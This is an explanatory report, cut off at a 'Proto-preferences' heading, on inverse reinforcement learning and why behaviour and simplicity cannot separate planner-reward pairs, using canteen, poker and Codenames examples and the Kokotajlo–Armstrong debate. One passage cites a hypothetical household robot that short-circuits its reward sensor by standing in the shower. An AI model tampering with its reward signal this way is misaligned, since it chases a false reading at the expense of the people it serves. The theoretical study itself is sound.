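# Inferring preferences by modelling the planner: how internal structure separates planner-reward pairs that produce the same policy

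## Policies, rewards and planners

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the branch of machine learning concerned with inferring what an agent wants from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward, a number that scores how well things are going, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. IRL starts with the behaviour and looks for the reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Rudolf Kalman had already asked in 1964 whether an observer could recover the costs that an optimal controller was minimising, and economists took up similar questions in the 1970s, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) recount in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*.

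The method now works at scale. In the largest published application known to Rawat and Rust (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), researchers at Google Maps fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The reward captures how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and recommending routes by it improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

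### Why infer a reward rather than copy the behaviour

An imitation learner predicts what the person would do in each situation, and then does that. This is simpler than inferring the person's preferences because it needs no theory of motives, and it may be enough when new situations resemble the recorded ones.

A copy of people's existing behaviour does not show what they would do if circumstances changed. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied so little that past behaviour hardly shows what Danes would do under a lower one. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues used car owners' choices under the existing tax to estimate their preferences, then computed what people with those preferences would do under other taxes. In their model, a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better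 off, raise more revenue and cut carbon emissions. Chan, Critch and Dragan, in *Human irrationality* (2021), point to a similar difficulty in robotics, where the robot's body may move differently from the demonstrator's. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, add the case in which a machine ought to do better than the person it learns from. For example, a machine that copied a driver exactly would brake late whenever the driver did.

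How accurate the inferred reward must be depends on its use. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that if IRL is used only to improve imitation, the inferred reward can misrepresent the person's motives without doing harm, as long as the imitation improves. Someone who wants to know what the person actually prefers needs the reward itself to be correct.

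### The formal pieces

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of an agent that makes a sequence of choices in a world that responds partly by chance. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In this report, an "environment" is an MDP without its reward function.

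A *policy*, written π, specifies what the agent does in every state, either as a single action or as a probability for each action. Theorists usually assume that the observer knows the whole policy. A real observer has only a finite record of behaviour, but the assumption separates ambiguity that more data could resolve from ambiguity that it could not. Any ambiguity that remains when the observer knows the whole policy will remain however long they watch the agent.

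A *reward function*, R, assigns a number to each state and action to represent the agent's preferences. Agents in an MDP care about the discounted total reward, which is the current reward plus γ times the next, plus γ² times the one after that, and so on. Q\*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on.

Armstrong and Mindermann define the *planner* as a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner covers everything about the agent except its reward, including skill, bias, forgetfulness, short-sightedness and false beliefs. For example, one planner might maximise reward perfectly, while another considers only the next step. A *planner-reward pair* (p, R) that yields the observed policy is a *decomposition* of that policy, and the observer's task is to find the right one.

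Ng and Russell assumed the flawless maximiser. People make mistakes, so much later work assumes *noisy rationality*, also called Boltzmann rationality, under which the agent chooses each action with probability

P(a | s) = exp(β Q\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q\*(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to the agent in state s. The better an action, the likelier the agent is to take it, but no action has probability zero. The rationality parameter β sets how sharply value governs choice. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and as β grows the agent comes ever closer to always picking the best action. (Some authors write the formula with a temperature τ = 1/β, so that a hot agent is an erratic one.)

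The same formula can describe quite different agents. Most IRL researchers treat the randomness as error. Rawat and Rust explain that economists derive identical choice probabilities from a person who makes no errors but whose tastes shift from moment to moment in ways the observer cannot see. One set of choices therefore fits two accounts of the planner, even before any estimation.

### Cake or salad

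A person eats at the same canteen every day. The canteen offers cake and salad, the person takes cake on 80% of days, and nothing later depends on the choice. This is about as small as an MDP gets, with one state, two actions and no future, so the value of each dish is just its reward. Write Δ for the reward gap, R(cake) − R(salad). With two options the noisy-rationality formula reduces to

P(cake) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)).

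Divide the probability of cake by the probability of salad, take the logarithm, and the result is

βΔ = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

The choices yield only this one equation. Observing ten thousand more lunches would let us estimate the 80% more precisely, but it would not show how the 1.39 divides between β and Δ. How long the person hesitates at the counter is a different kind of evidence. Here are three ways to divide the 1.39.

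| β | Δ | βΔ | P(cake) | What the pair implies about the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 80% | Prefers cake by a wide margin, chooses rather noisily |
| 2 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 80% | Prefers cake by half that margin, chooses more carefully |
| −1 | −1.39 | 1.39 | 80% | Prefers salad, and tends to take the dish they like less |

All three fit equally well, and under the last one the person prefers salad.

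The standard definition requires β to be positive, which rules out the last row, but this requirement is an assumption that doesn't come from the observed lunches. The interpretation in that row isn't absurd, since many people intend to eat salad, give in when they see the cake, and would describe most of their lunches as lapses. A negative β is a crude model of weak will, but it is the simplest way to ask whether the 80% reflect the person's preference and the 20% are mistakes, or the other way round.

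### Three kinds of ambiguity

The first two rows of the table differ only in scale. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that multiplying a reward function by a positive number, or adding the same constant everywhere, leaves an optimal agent's behaviour unchanged in every possible environment. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states therefore express the same preferences as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. With a noisily rational agent, behaviour alone doesn't separate the scale of the reward from β. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, show that in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, a very rational player with little at stake behaves exactly like an erratic player with a great deal at stake. They therefore fix the overall size of the reward by assumption. If the assumed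 size is wrong, the estimate of the temperature shifts in proportion to the error, but in a simulation with errors of up to a factor of ten, the relative weights of the features in the reward stayed accurate.

Ambiguity of scale is therefore harmless for most purposes. Anyone choosing on this person's behalf would make the same choice under (1, 1.39) as under (2, 0.69). The scale matters when the chooser must weigh this person's lunch against somebody else's, because the size of the gap then counts. The ambiguity covers only positive multiples, so it doesn't justify treating either of these pairs as equivalent to (−1, −1.39).

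A different ambiguity arises when two reward functions produce the same behaviour in one environment but not in others. Amin and Singh draw a small maze in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. The agent may value only x, or it may also get a smaller reward at a square y that happens to lie on a shortest path. Moving the walls can distinguish these cases, though watching the agent in the original maze can't. In one altered maze the agent's route reveals that y is worth something. In another the agent goes to y instead when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, which shows roughly how the two rewards compare. Amin and Singh show that if the experimenter can design environments freely, the number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. The experimenter first finds the agent's best and worst states by comparing states with each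 other. The agent then chooses between getting each remaining state for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst, and the experimenter adjusts the odds until the state's value is narrowed to a small range.

Cao and colleagues reach a similar result for an agent whose choices follow a close variant of the noisy-rationality formula, and they count exactly how many numbers remain unknown. With n states and k actions, the reward function has nk unknown numbers. The policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. The remaining n, one per state, correspond to the long-run value of being in each state. The observer therefore cannot tell whether an action is rewarded at once or leads to a state where rewards come later. Watching the same agent in a second, sufficiently different environment, or with a second discount rate, determines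 the reward up to a constant. Skalse and Abate find that, under the standard models of behaviour, this ambiguity does no harm while the learned reward is used in the environment it came from, but that nobody can guarantee the reward will transfer to a new one.

Both remedies depend on knowing the planner. Amin and Singh assume that the agent is perfectly optimal, and Cao and colleagues assume that the noise level is known. If the planner is unknown, there is a *planner ambiguity*, which Armstrong and Mindermann add to Amin and Singh's classification. Observing the agent in more environments does not necessarily remove this ambiguity.

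The canteen example shows why. Suppose the canteen begins to offer soup on some days, and the person takes soup over salad 60% of the time. Under β = 1, soup is worth ln 1.5, or about 0.41, more than salad, and cake is worth 1.39 more. Under β = −1, soup is worth 0.41 less than salad, and cake 1.39 less. If the canteen then offers cake and soup together for the first time, both accounts predict that the person will take cake on 73% of days, so observing the choice cannot favour one account over the other. The same problem arises for any planner and reward. For any planner p, Armstrong and Mindermann define its negative, −p, as the planner that does with a reward R whatever p would do with −R. When −p is paired with −R, the two minus signs cancel, so the reversed pair behaves exactly as the original does in every environment.

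New environments separate some planners. Someone who looks one step ahead and someone who looks ten may act alike in a small maze and differently in a large one. But an observer can use these differences only after narrowing down the possible planners, and the basis for doing so comes from outside the data. An observer can also hold the reward fixed and learn about the planner. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers took the reward as known, 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and inferred what the servers believed about where to aim. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that when neither the planner nor the reward is fixed, the policy does not determine the reward, and that a preference for simple explanations does not help.

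The choice between these pairs doesn't matter for forecasting lunches, since they all give the same forecasts, but it matters to someone who will act on the inferred reward. A helper that orders for the person would order cake every day if it used (1, 1.39) or (2, 0.69), and salad every day if it used (−1, −1.39). Suppose the person actually prefers cake, by 1.39. Left alone, they lose 1.39 on one day in five, an average of 0.28 per lunch, and they would lose the same with a helper that copied their habits. The helper that orders cake reduces the loss to zero, while the one that orders salad raises it to 1.39 per lunch, five times the loss without help. Its designers could not detect the mistake by testing its predictions, because its model of the person predicts their choices correctly. If the person actually prefers salad by the same amount, they lose 1.11 per lunch with the helper that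 copies them, 1.39 with the one that orders cake, and nothing with the one that orders salad. Copying is therefore never the worst of the three, whereas acting on an inferred reward either eliminates the loss or makes it larger than it would be without help, depending on whether the inferred sign is right, which the lunches do not reveal.

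## Why behaviour and simplicity do not single out one pair

The reversed pair in the canteen example is one of many pairs that produce the same policy. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function can explain any policy, given a suitable planner. They also claim that preferring simple explanations does not help single out one pair. They prove part of this claim and conjecture the rest, and the main dispute about the paper concerns the conjecture.

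In this setting, a policy picks one definite action in each state, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. The observer knows the whole policy and has to choose among the planner-reward pairs that produce it, called *compatible* pairs.

### Any reward fits any policy

Theorem 1 of the paper states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. A person with this planner would eat the same lunches whether they loved or hated cake. The theorem also states that any planner capable of producing π does so for at least one reward function. Behaviour can therefore rule out some planners, such as one that always returns salad when the person sometimes takes cake, but it can't rule out any reward function.

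The constant planner is a poor model of anybody, and it is tempting to dismiss the theorem for that reason. But an observer who dismisses it is relying on a view about which planners are plausible, and the behaviour did not supply that view. The same gap appears if the observer reasons in probabilities. To work out how likely the observed policy is under a reward R, they have to average over planners:

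P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners p, and P(p) is the plausibility of each planner before any observation. Without P(p) the sum has no value. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as an instance of David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

Asking the person what they prefer does not solve the problem, because speech is also behaviour and so is already part of the policy. If someone says after lunch that they wish they had taken the salad, this is evidence that they prefer salad only if the observer assumes that the person's remarks about food are more reliable than their choices.

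### Half of the worst possible loss

A helper who doesn't know a person's reward might look for a cautious policy that does tolerably well under every candidate reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves a limit on how well this can work. The proof concerns a robot whose reward signal may be false, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to people whose planning may be faulty.

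Write V(π, R) for the total reward that policy π can expect to collect under R. The *regret* of π under R is the gap between the best policy and π:

Reg(π, R) = max V − V(π, R),

where the maximum is over all policies. Now consider −R. Every policy's total changes sign, so the worst policy under R becomes the best under −R, and the regret of π under −R is V(π, R) − min V. Adding the two regrets cancels V(π, R) and leaves max V − min V, which is the regret of the worst possible policy. Two numbers with a fixed sum cannot both be less than half of it. So for any policy the helper picks, some reward function makes its regret at least half as large as the greatest regret that any policy could have. (Everitt and colleagues use rewards between 0 and 1, so they pair R with 1 − R instead of −R.)

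In the canteen, the two possible losses of the helper that copied the person's habits, 0.28 and 1.11 per lunch, add up to 1.39. Ordering each dish half the time limits the loss to about 0.70 in either case, which is the best possible guarantee. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a similar example with two states, where the true reward may be for being in one or the other. No policy guarantees more than alternating between them, which loses half of the attainable value in either case.

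This is a worst-case bound, so a helper with a good guess about the person may lose nothing. It also relies on allowing every possible planner. Everitt and colleagues describe a household robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The robot may distrust that reading and bake cakes instead, but the reading for cakes might be the false one. They call their result unsurprising, because if any corruption is possible, the signal has no real connection with the true reward. A conference referee for Armstrong and Mindermann thought that moving the theorem from corrupt signals to irrational planners had taken little work, and advised them to emphasise simplicity, where the paper has something new.

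### Three degenerate pairs

A deterministic version of the canteen has two states and two actions. Salad is always by the till. Cake is by the till on some days and at the back of the room on others. The person's policy, π, is to take cake when it is by the till and salad when it isn't.

For any policy π, Armstrong and Mindermann construct three compatible planner-reward pairs. The first combines the indifferent planner, the constant planner of Theorem 1, with a reward of zero everywhere. The second combines a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function R<sub>π</sub> that gives 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else. The third negates both the planner and the reward function of the second. The table shows these three pairs for the canteen, followed by two that an ordinary observer might suggest.

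| Pair | Reward for cake and salad, cake by the till | Reward for cake and salad, cake at the back | How the planner chooses | What a helper maximising this reward would order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | Follows π whatever the reward | Anything |
| Greedy | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | Takes the dish with the highest reward | Whatever the person would have taken |
| Anti-greedy | −1 and 0 | 0 and −1 | Takes the dish with the lowest reward | Whatever the person would have left |
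| Tempted | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | Takes the better dish, but gives in to cake by the till | Always salad |
| Inattentive | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | Takes the better dish, but overlooks the back of the room | Always cake |

All five pairs produce π. The first three are the *degenerate* pairs. In the indifferent pair, the planner contains all the information about the person, and in the greedy pair, the reward does. Neither person can make a mistake, because the indifferent person has nothing to gain and the greedy person always gets the maximum reward. The anti-greedy person makes a mistake at every lunch. Most people would reject these three pairs and argue about the last two.

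### Measuring simplicity

This kind of ambiguity rarely troubles scientists. Infinitely many rules continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, yet nearly everyone writes 10 next because adding two is the simplest rule. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong recalls that he at first expected simplicity to help infer preferences too.

He and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K, the length of the shortest program that prints a description of an object. A string of a million nines has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record. To turn K into a prior, an observer can give each hypothesis a weight of 2<sup>−K</sup>, so each extra bit of program halves the weight.

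K depends on the programming language. Translating from one language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, but that number depends on the two languages and has no upper limit. One could design a language where the program "0" prints the true planner-reward pair and every other pair needs a very long program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claims to languages that have short programs for a few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward or building R<sub>π</sub> from π. Ordinary programming languages meet this condition. Finding the highest-reward action, for example, needs only a loop and a comparison.

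Their proof that the degenerate pairs are simple starts from the simplest compatible pair. Applying its planner to its reward gives π and takes a few more bits. A few more turn π into the indifferent planner, which ignores its input and runs π, and the zero reward adds almost none. The other two degenerate pairs need a similar wrapper. This proves that if the simplest compatible pair takes a million bits and the longest wrapper takes 200, none of the three degenerate pairs takes more than 1,000,200.

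The theorem does not show that a degenerate pair is the simplest. A gap of 200 bits is small compared with a million, but under the 2<sup>−K</sup> prior it makes the shorter program about 10<sup>60</sup> times as probable. The same referee of Armstrong and Mindermann's submitted draft complained that the constant could be large, because one number had to cover several constructions. Occam's razor favours a degenerate pair over the right one only if the right one's complexity exceeds the minimum by more than the length of the wrapper.

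### Other ways to measure complexity

The greedy pair's program is short but slow. The planner looks up k rewards to choose among k dishes, and each lookup runs π again. A measure that penalised running time might therefore rule this pair out. Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such measures in an appendix, one that adds the running time to the program's length and one that adds the logarithm of the running time. Neither measure rules out the indifferent pair, because it runs π once and so takes no longer than the policy itself.

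The proof that the greedy and anti-greedy pairs are fast lets the planner read the program that computes the reward. If the program has the form "run π, and return 1 if the answer matches this action", the planner skips the comparisons, runs π once and returns the result. The paper only sketches this proof, and letting the planner read the program changes what a planner is, from a function of rewards to a function of programs. The indifferent pair is fast without this change, so it is enough to show that a penalty on running time does not remove every degenerate pair.

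Limiting the complexity of one half of the pair doesn't work either. The indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward, and the other two have very simple planners. Requiring the halves to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but not mixtures of them. For instance, a mixed planner in the canteen could follow π regardless of reward when the cake is by the till and act greedily when it is at the back.

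Machine-learning engineers usually favour simplicity through regularisation, which penalises a model for large or numerous parameters. In his introduction to Armstrong's essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah points out that the proof is about Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to regularisation in general. He takes the proof only as a hint that regularisation would also fail.

### Is the reasonable pair complex?

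Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair *reasonable* if it agrees with human judgements about what is rational and what is a mistake. They conjecture that every reasonable pair is well above the minimum complexity, and they give three arguments for this rather than a proof. A proof would be hard to give without defining "reasonable" exactly, which would come close to solving the original problem.

A reasonable planner-reward pair contains a lot of detail about a person's biases. In one well-known experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods. A reasonable pair must specify the size of this effect for each person and each product, and account for the effect being stronger for chocolate than for wine. More generally, anyone who has the pair can compute how far the person falls short of their own best policy in every state.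 In the greedy and indifferent pairs, that shortfall is zero everywhere, which takes no space to write down.

Their second argument is that judgements about rationality vary, so choosing one decomposition adds information that the policy doesn't contain. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of gambles in which many people's choices violate the standard axioms of rational choice, the participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A decomposition would therefore partly reflect the culture and history of whoever made it. The third argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple route from behaviour to preferences without finding one.

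### Does the argument also defeat physics?

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher and forecaster, replied that the same reasoning would make Occam's razor useless in physics, a conclusion few people draw. Physicists explain the history of the universe, E, by a set of laws L acting on initial conditions C, so that L(C) = E. Two degenerate explanations also produce E. In one, the initial conditions are an empty void and the law is "E happens". In the other, the initial conditions are the whole of E and the law does nothing. Both are at most slightly longer than the simplest pair of laws and conditions, since that pair can be used to write down E. The three arguments for complexity also apply to physics. The true laws and conditions are complicated, they contain information that E lacks, and physicists have searched for them for centuries without finishing.

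Kokotajlo also identified the gap in the argument. Suppose that the shortest way to write down a person's policy is to specify their real planner and real reward and apply the planner to the reward. Each degenerate pair contains a copy of the policy, so its shortest program would contain the reasonable pair plus a wrapper, and would be slightly longer. He called this the Occam sufficiency hypothesis. It is consistent with everything that Armstrong and Mindermann prove. Their first argument doesn't rule it out, because the reasonable pair can be very complex and still be the simplest source of an equally complex policy.

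Armstrong answered with an argument about file compression. He said that a reasonable planner-reward pair yields both the policy and the pattern of the person's biases. If the biases are at least partly independent of the policy, a file that unpacks into both must be larger than one that unpacks into the policy alone. Kokotajlo objected that this assumes what is in dispute, because under his hypothesis the shortest file for the policy already contains the biases. Armstrong conceded that a simple way to compute the biases from the policy might exist, but took the fact that nobody has found one as evidence against it.

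Their disagreement is about one quantity, the number of extra bits needed to describe the person's biases to someone who already has the shortest program for their policy. The number is close to zero if that program applies the real planner to the real reward, but it may be large if the program works in some other way. Nobody knows which is the case. The long record of failed attempts to identify biases is weaker evidence for a large number than it looks, because philosophers and economists never had a complete policy to work from and wanted a method that somebody could carry out. Kolmogorov complexity puts no limit on running time, so a short program that would take longer than the age of the universe to recover the biases still counts as simple.

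Shah's answer to Kokotajlo gives more reason to doubt the hypothesis. He accepted that the argument carries over to physics, and doubted that simplicity and predictive accuracy alone would produce laws that could predict what would have happened under other conditions. If they did, he thought, it would be because the universe really runs on simple laws that hold whatever the initial conditions. But he would be astonished if people really had a reward in their heads that they were trying to maximise. Kokotajlo did not believe the hypothesis and denied only that the paper had refuted it. He expected the simplest model of a brain to have many components, with no obvious way to tell which ones a helper should serve and which it should correct. If that is right, Occam's razor could lead to the correct model of a person without showing what that person prefers.

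Shah also argued that if a great many decompositions have about the same complexity, the intended one has a negligible chance of being the simplest. This follows only if the simplest one is effectively a random draw. As Kokotajlo replied, anyone can make endless near-copies of a good theory by adding small twists, but each copy is a little longer than the original.

The comparison with physics also fails in a way that counts against the hypothesis. The same law of motion applies to millions of different situations within one history of the universe, so physicists can see how its output varies with its input. A planner's input is a reward, and a person's life shows the planner applied to just one. To see it applied to other rewards, the observer must already know what the person wants in some situations, as the tennis researchers did. Armstrong drew a related distinction between knowing a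 policy and splitting it into a planner and a reward. A policy already includes what the person would do in situations that never arise, so it corresponds to everything a physicist could hope to find out. Even unlimited data and reasoning power would not determine how to split it.

Simplicity may still be useful once other assumptions have narrowed the set of candidate pairs. Kokotajlo gave the example of someone who donates to charity rarely, conspicuously and to little effect. This person may want to help the poor but be hindered by a series of separate biases, or they may want other people to think that they care. The second explanation is much simpler, and many observers would find it more convincing for that reason. But both explanations assume that the person is roughly competent at getting what they want, which already rules out a planner that produces the same donations with no motive.

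### The reversed pair

A short program can convert a pair (p, R) into its reversal (−p, −R) by inserting two minus signs. The conversion works in both directions, so the complexities of the two pairs differ by at most the length of that program. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this for every compatible pair, including the reasonable one. Even if the Occam sufficiency hypothesis were true and the reasonable pair were the simplest, its reversal would be only a few bits more complex.

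A few bits could matter to an observer who applied the prior strictly, since a ten-bit difference gives odds of about a thousand to one. But those bits may not favour the right pair. Control engineers usually minimise a cost, while reinforcement-learning researchers maximise a reward. The same program, which calculates a number for each dish and picks the dish with the lowest, could describe a person who sensibly avoids costs or one who perversely avoids rewards. Which of these two pairs is shorter depends on conventions of notation.

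Kokotajlo thought that this argument, too, proved too much. If Occam's razor cannot separate a planner-reward pair from its double negation, it should also be unable to separate any theory from a version with two cancelling changes. He is right that such versions exist in every field. Physicists can ignore them as long as they make the same predictions, but a helper can't, because it acts on the reward alone and the double negation reverses the reward's sign.

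Excluding the reversed pair takes little information. In the discussion of his essay, Armstrong agreed that a single bit rules out any one reward function, and that saying people are neither always rational nor always anti-rational rules out several at once. One commenter thought everyday behaviour was enough, because they had picked up a knife and made a sandwich when they could have stabbed themselves, and the reversed reward implies that they wanted to be stabbed. That behaviour fits both pairs. Almost everybody would still exclude the reversed one, because they already believe that people don't want to be stabbed. Armstrong and Mindermann call a belief of this kind a *normative assumption*. They conclude that people must share many such assumptions, since people routinely judge one another's motives and often agree.

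It is harder to say how many assumptions are enough, because negation is only one of many changes that undo themselves when applied twice. Another is to flip the sign of every reward that has to do with food. If we make this change to the person's reward, and pair the result with a planner that flips those signs again before doing what the original planner would do, the two flips cancel and the policy stays the same. But the new reward matches the person's real preferences about everything except food, so an assumption that rules out wholly anti-rational planners doesn't exclude this pair. The same can be done with work, money or health.

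The commenter believed that a few more obvious constraints would deal with such cases, such as requiring that people do better than chance at getting what they want. Another participant asked what would happen if human actions were making a terrible future more likely than random actions would. A machine that relied on the constraint might infer that people wanted that future. Armstrong thought that each constraint removes some wrong answers but leaves many others that are simpler than the right one, so a designer who added enough constraints would have specified the right answer by hand. He didn't prove this, and the commenter never produced a list of constraints that worked.

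The policy leaves out how a person reaches a decision, and some of the missing information may lie there. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest this in another appendix, where two programs make the same poker play for apparently opposite reasons.

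## What looking inside the algorithm adds

Two programs can sort the same list of names, one by swapping neighbours until nothing is out of place, the other by sorting each half and merging the halves. Someone who sees only the sorted lists can't tell which program made them, but a programmer who reads the code can. The theorem that any reward fits any policy concerns an observer who sees only the policy, which corresponds to the sorted lists. Armstrong and Mindermann define a planner as a function, and two functions are the same if they always give the same output for the same input, a principle mathematicians call *extensionality*. The definition leaves out the steps between input and output, so those steps can't help the observer choose between planner-reward pairs that produce the same policy.

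Armstrong proposes to get around the theorem by studying those steps. One reader of his posts asked where the extra evidence could come from, since the theorem holds even when the observer knows the whole policy. Armstrong answered that the internal structure of the algorithm is not part of the policy. The theorem remains true, but it does not cover an observer who can see more than behaviour.

### Alice's poker hand

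His main example is a hand of poker between Alice and Bob. Alice must either call, which means matching Bob's bet and comparing cards, or fold, which means giving up the hand. She may want money and so hope to win, or she may want Bob to like her and so hope to call and lose. She can't see Bob's cards. He has been playing confidently, but only one combination would let him win.

Alice's program makes two rough estimates of her chance of winning. The card estimate, h₁, compares her cards and those on the table with a random hand for Bob. The manner estimate, h₂, depends only on how Bob is behaving. The program then takes a weighted average,

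P = a h₁ + (1 − a) h₂,

where a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far Alice trusts the cards over Bob's manner. She calls if P is above 0.5 and folds otherwise. Changing "above" to "below" gives a program for an Alice who seems to want to lose. Suppose that her cards are strong, so h₁ = 0.9, and that Bob looks sure of himself, so h₂ = 0.2.

| What Alice goes by | Rule | Estimate | Action | What she seems to expect | What she seems to want |
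|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards only (a = 1) | Call if above 0.5 | 0.9 | Calls | To win | To win |
| Manner only (a = 0) | Call if above 0.5 | 0.2 | Folds | To lose | To win |
| Cards only (a = 1) | Call if below 0.5 | 0.9 | Folds | To win | To lose |
| Manner only (a = 0) | Call if below 0.5 | 0.2 | Calls | To lose | To lose |

Two of these programs call, apparently for opposite reasons, and the same ambiguity arises for weights in between. With these numbers, P = 0.2 + 0.7a, which is above 0.5 when a is above 3/7, or about 0.43. So when Alice calls, Bob can infer that she either wants to win and gives the cards a weight above 0.43, or wants to lose and gives them a weight below it. Someone reading the program would see both the weight and the direction of the comparison.

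This doesn't yet overcome the theorem, because the two programs that call have different policies. If Alice's cards are strong and Bob looks nervous, both estimates are high. The Alice who judges by her cards and wants to win still calls, while the one who judges by Bob's manner and wants to lose folds. Readers pointed out that a little more observation would distinguish the two anyway, such as seeing how Alice responds when Bob flirts, what she tells her closest friends, or what she does after glimpsing his cards.

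Armstrong accepts this in *Figuring out what Alice wants*, but argues that such observers are relying on a detailed model of humans. Without that model, they couldn't distinguish the money-loving Alice from a possible agent who loves Bob but acts exactly as she does in every situation, including in what she tells her friends. We wouldn't recognise such an agent as human.

A small version of the counterpart is easy to write. Suppose one program computes h₁ and calls if it is above 0.5, while a second program computes 1 − h₁ and calls if that is below 0.5. The two agree on every hand, since 1 − h₁ is below 0.5 exactly when h₁ is above it. If the second program's number is Alice's estimate of her chance of losing, she wants to win and calls when she thinks she is more likely to win than lose. If it is her estimate of her chance of winning, she has the strength of every hand backwards and is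 playing to lose. Both descriptions fit the same line of code, so besides reading the code, the observer has to know what the number represents.

### Three levels of access

Armstrong distinguishes these kinds of knowledge using terms from *system identification*, the branch of engineering concerned with building mathematical models of machines from measurements. An observer with *black-box access* can put the agent in any situation and record what it does, and so learn its policy. With *white-box access*, the observer can also follow the algorithm step by step. With *structured white-box access*, Armstrong's own term, the observer also knows what each part of the algorithm means.

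An observer could have three levels of access to a robot's software. With black-box access, the observer can run the program but not read its code. With white-box access, the observer can read the code, but every variable and function name has been replaced with a random string, so the observer can see that one module feeds another without knowing what either is for. With structured white-box access, the names are informative. In Alice's case, black-box access gives a complete list of when she calls, and white-box access gives the two functions, the weight and the comparison with 0.5. The label "estimate of her chance of winning" is available only with structured access, and the last two columns of the table depend on it.

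Full access at one level gives full knowledge at that level, so the difficulty lies in getting from one level to the next. Engineers face this difficulty in going from a black-box to a white-box model, because many algorithms fit the same measurements. For example, one can always add a calculation whose result the machine discards. Physicists had two very different formulations of quantum mechanics, one using matrices and the other waves, before they showed that the two were equivalent. Engineers mostly choose whichever model suits the job. A straight line through the data may be good enough for rough control of a machine but useless for calibrating a particle detector. They may also take a *grey-box* approach, in which they choose a class of models in advance and use the measurements to select one from it. Fitting β and Δ to somebody's lunches is a grey-box method in which the noisy-rationality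 formula defines the class.

Armstrong thinks simplicity is a good guide for inferring an algorithm from behaviour. He doesn't think it helps with inferring what the algorithm's parts mean, because one can usually rearrange their labels without adding complexity.

People observe each other's behaviour from outside, but they also have a theory of mind, an instinctive understanding of what goes on in other people, which lets them label that behaviour without having to work it out. When a speaker freezes on stage, for example, the audience takes it for fear. Because people largely share these labels, Armstrong calls inferring human preferences "impossible in theory, but doable in practice".

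### What the numbers stand for

Alice's card estimate is easier to label than her manner estimate. The card estimate rises whenever her hand improves against a random one, and hardly anyone would dispute that it measures the strength of her hand. The code shows the manner estimate only as a number that falls when Bob looks confident. Alice may regard Bob as a skilled bluffer, so that the more confident he looks, the weaker she takes his hand to be. In that case, with the same code, a reading of 0.2 means that she expects to win, and the Alice in the bottom row of the table is calling to win money.

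Armstrong suggests some evidence that would support the original label. The manner estimate might be a learning program that corrects itself in the right direction, giving a lower number for a certain manner after Bob has shown it and turned out to hold strong cards. It might also take Alice's own cards as an input and rise when they improve. An estimate of her chance of winning should behave in both of these ways.

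The learning test works only if Alice learns properly, and in Armstrong's other example she doesn't. In the word game Codenames, one player gives a clue that should lead a teammate to the right word on the table. The words left are Dolphin, New York, Comet and Lice. Bob has Dolphin in mind and says "Aquatic". Alice's program contains a map of how closely Bob associates words, and it picks the word nearest to the clue. The map wrongly puts New York nearest, perhaps because the city is on the coast, and it becomes less accurate with every round.

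An observer who found only the map might reasonably call it a map of what Bob doesn't mean and conclude that Alice was losing on purpose. Armstrong would instead say that she was trying to understand Bob and failing if the map were part of a much larger model of Bob, which she used whenever she saw or thought about him, and if the map worked as a map of word associations in other contexts.

This answer doesn't work for small programs, because a few lines of code have too few connections to fix what their variables mean. We therefore can't tell what Alice wants from the poker program alone. Armstrong argues that only a few ways of labelling the parts make sense for agents that have a rich internal structure and deal successfully with the real world. He gives examples but no proof. His argument also reintroduces a mild assumption about rationality, because labelling one part of Alice as faulty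 depends on other parts of her working as they should.

### Proto-preferences

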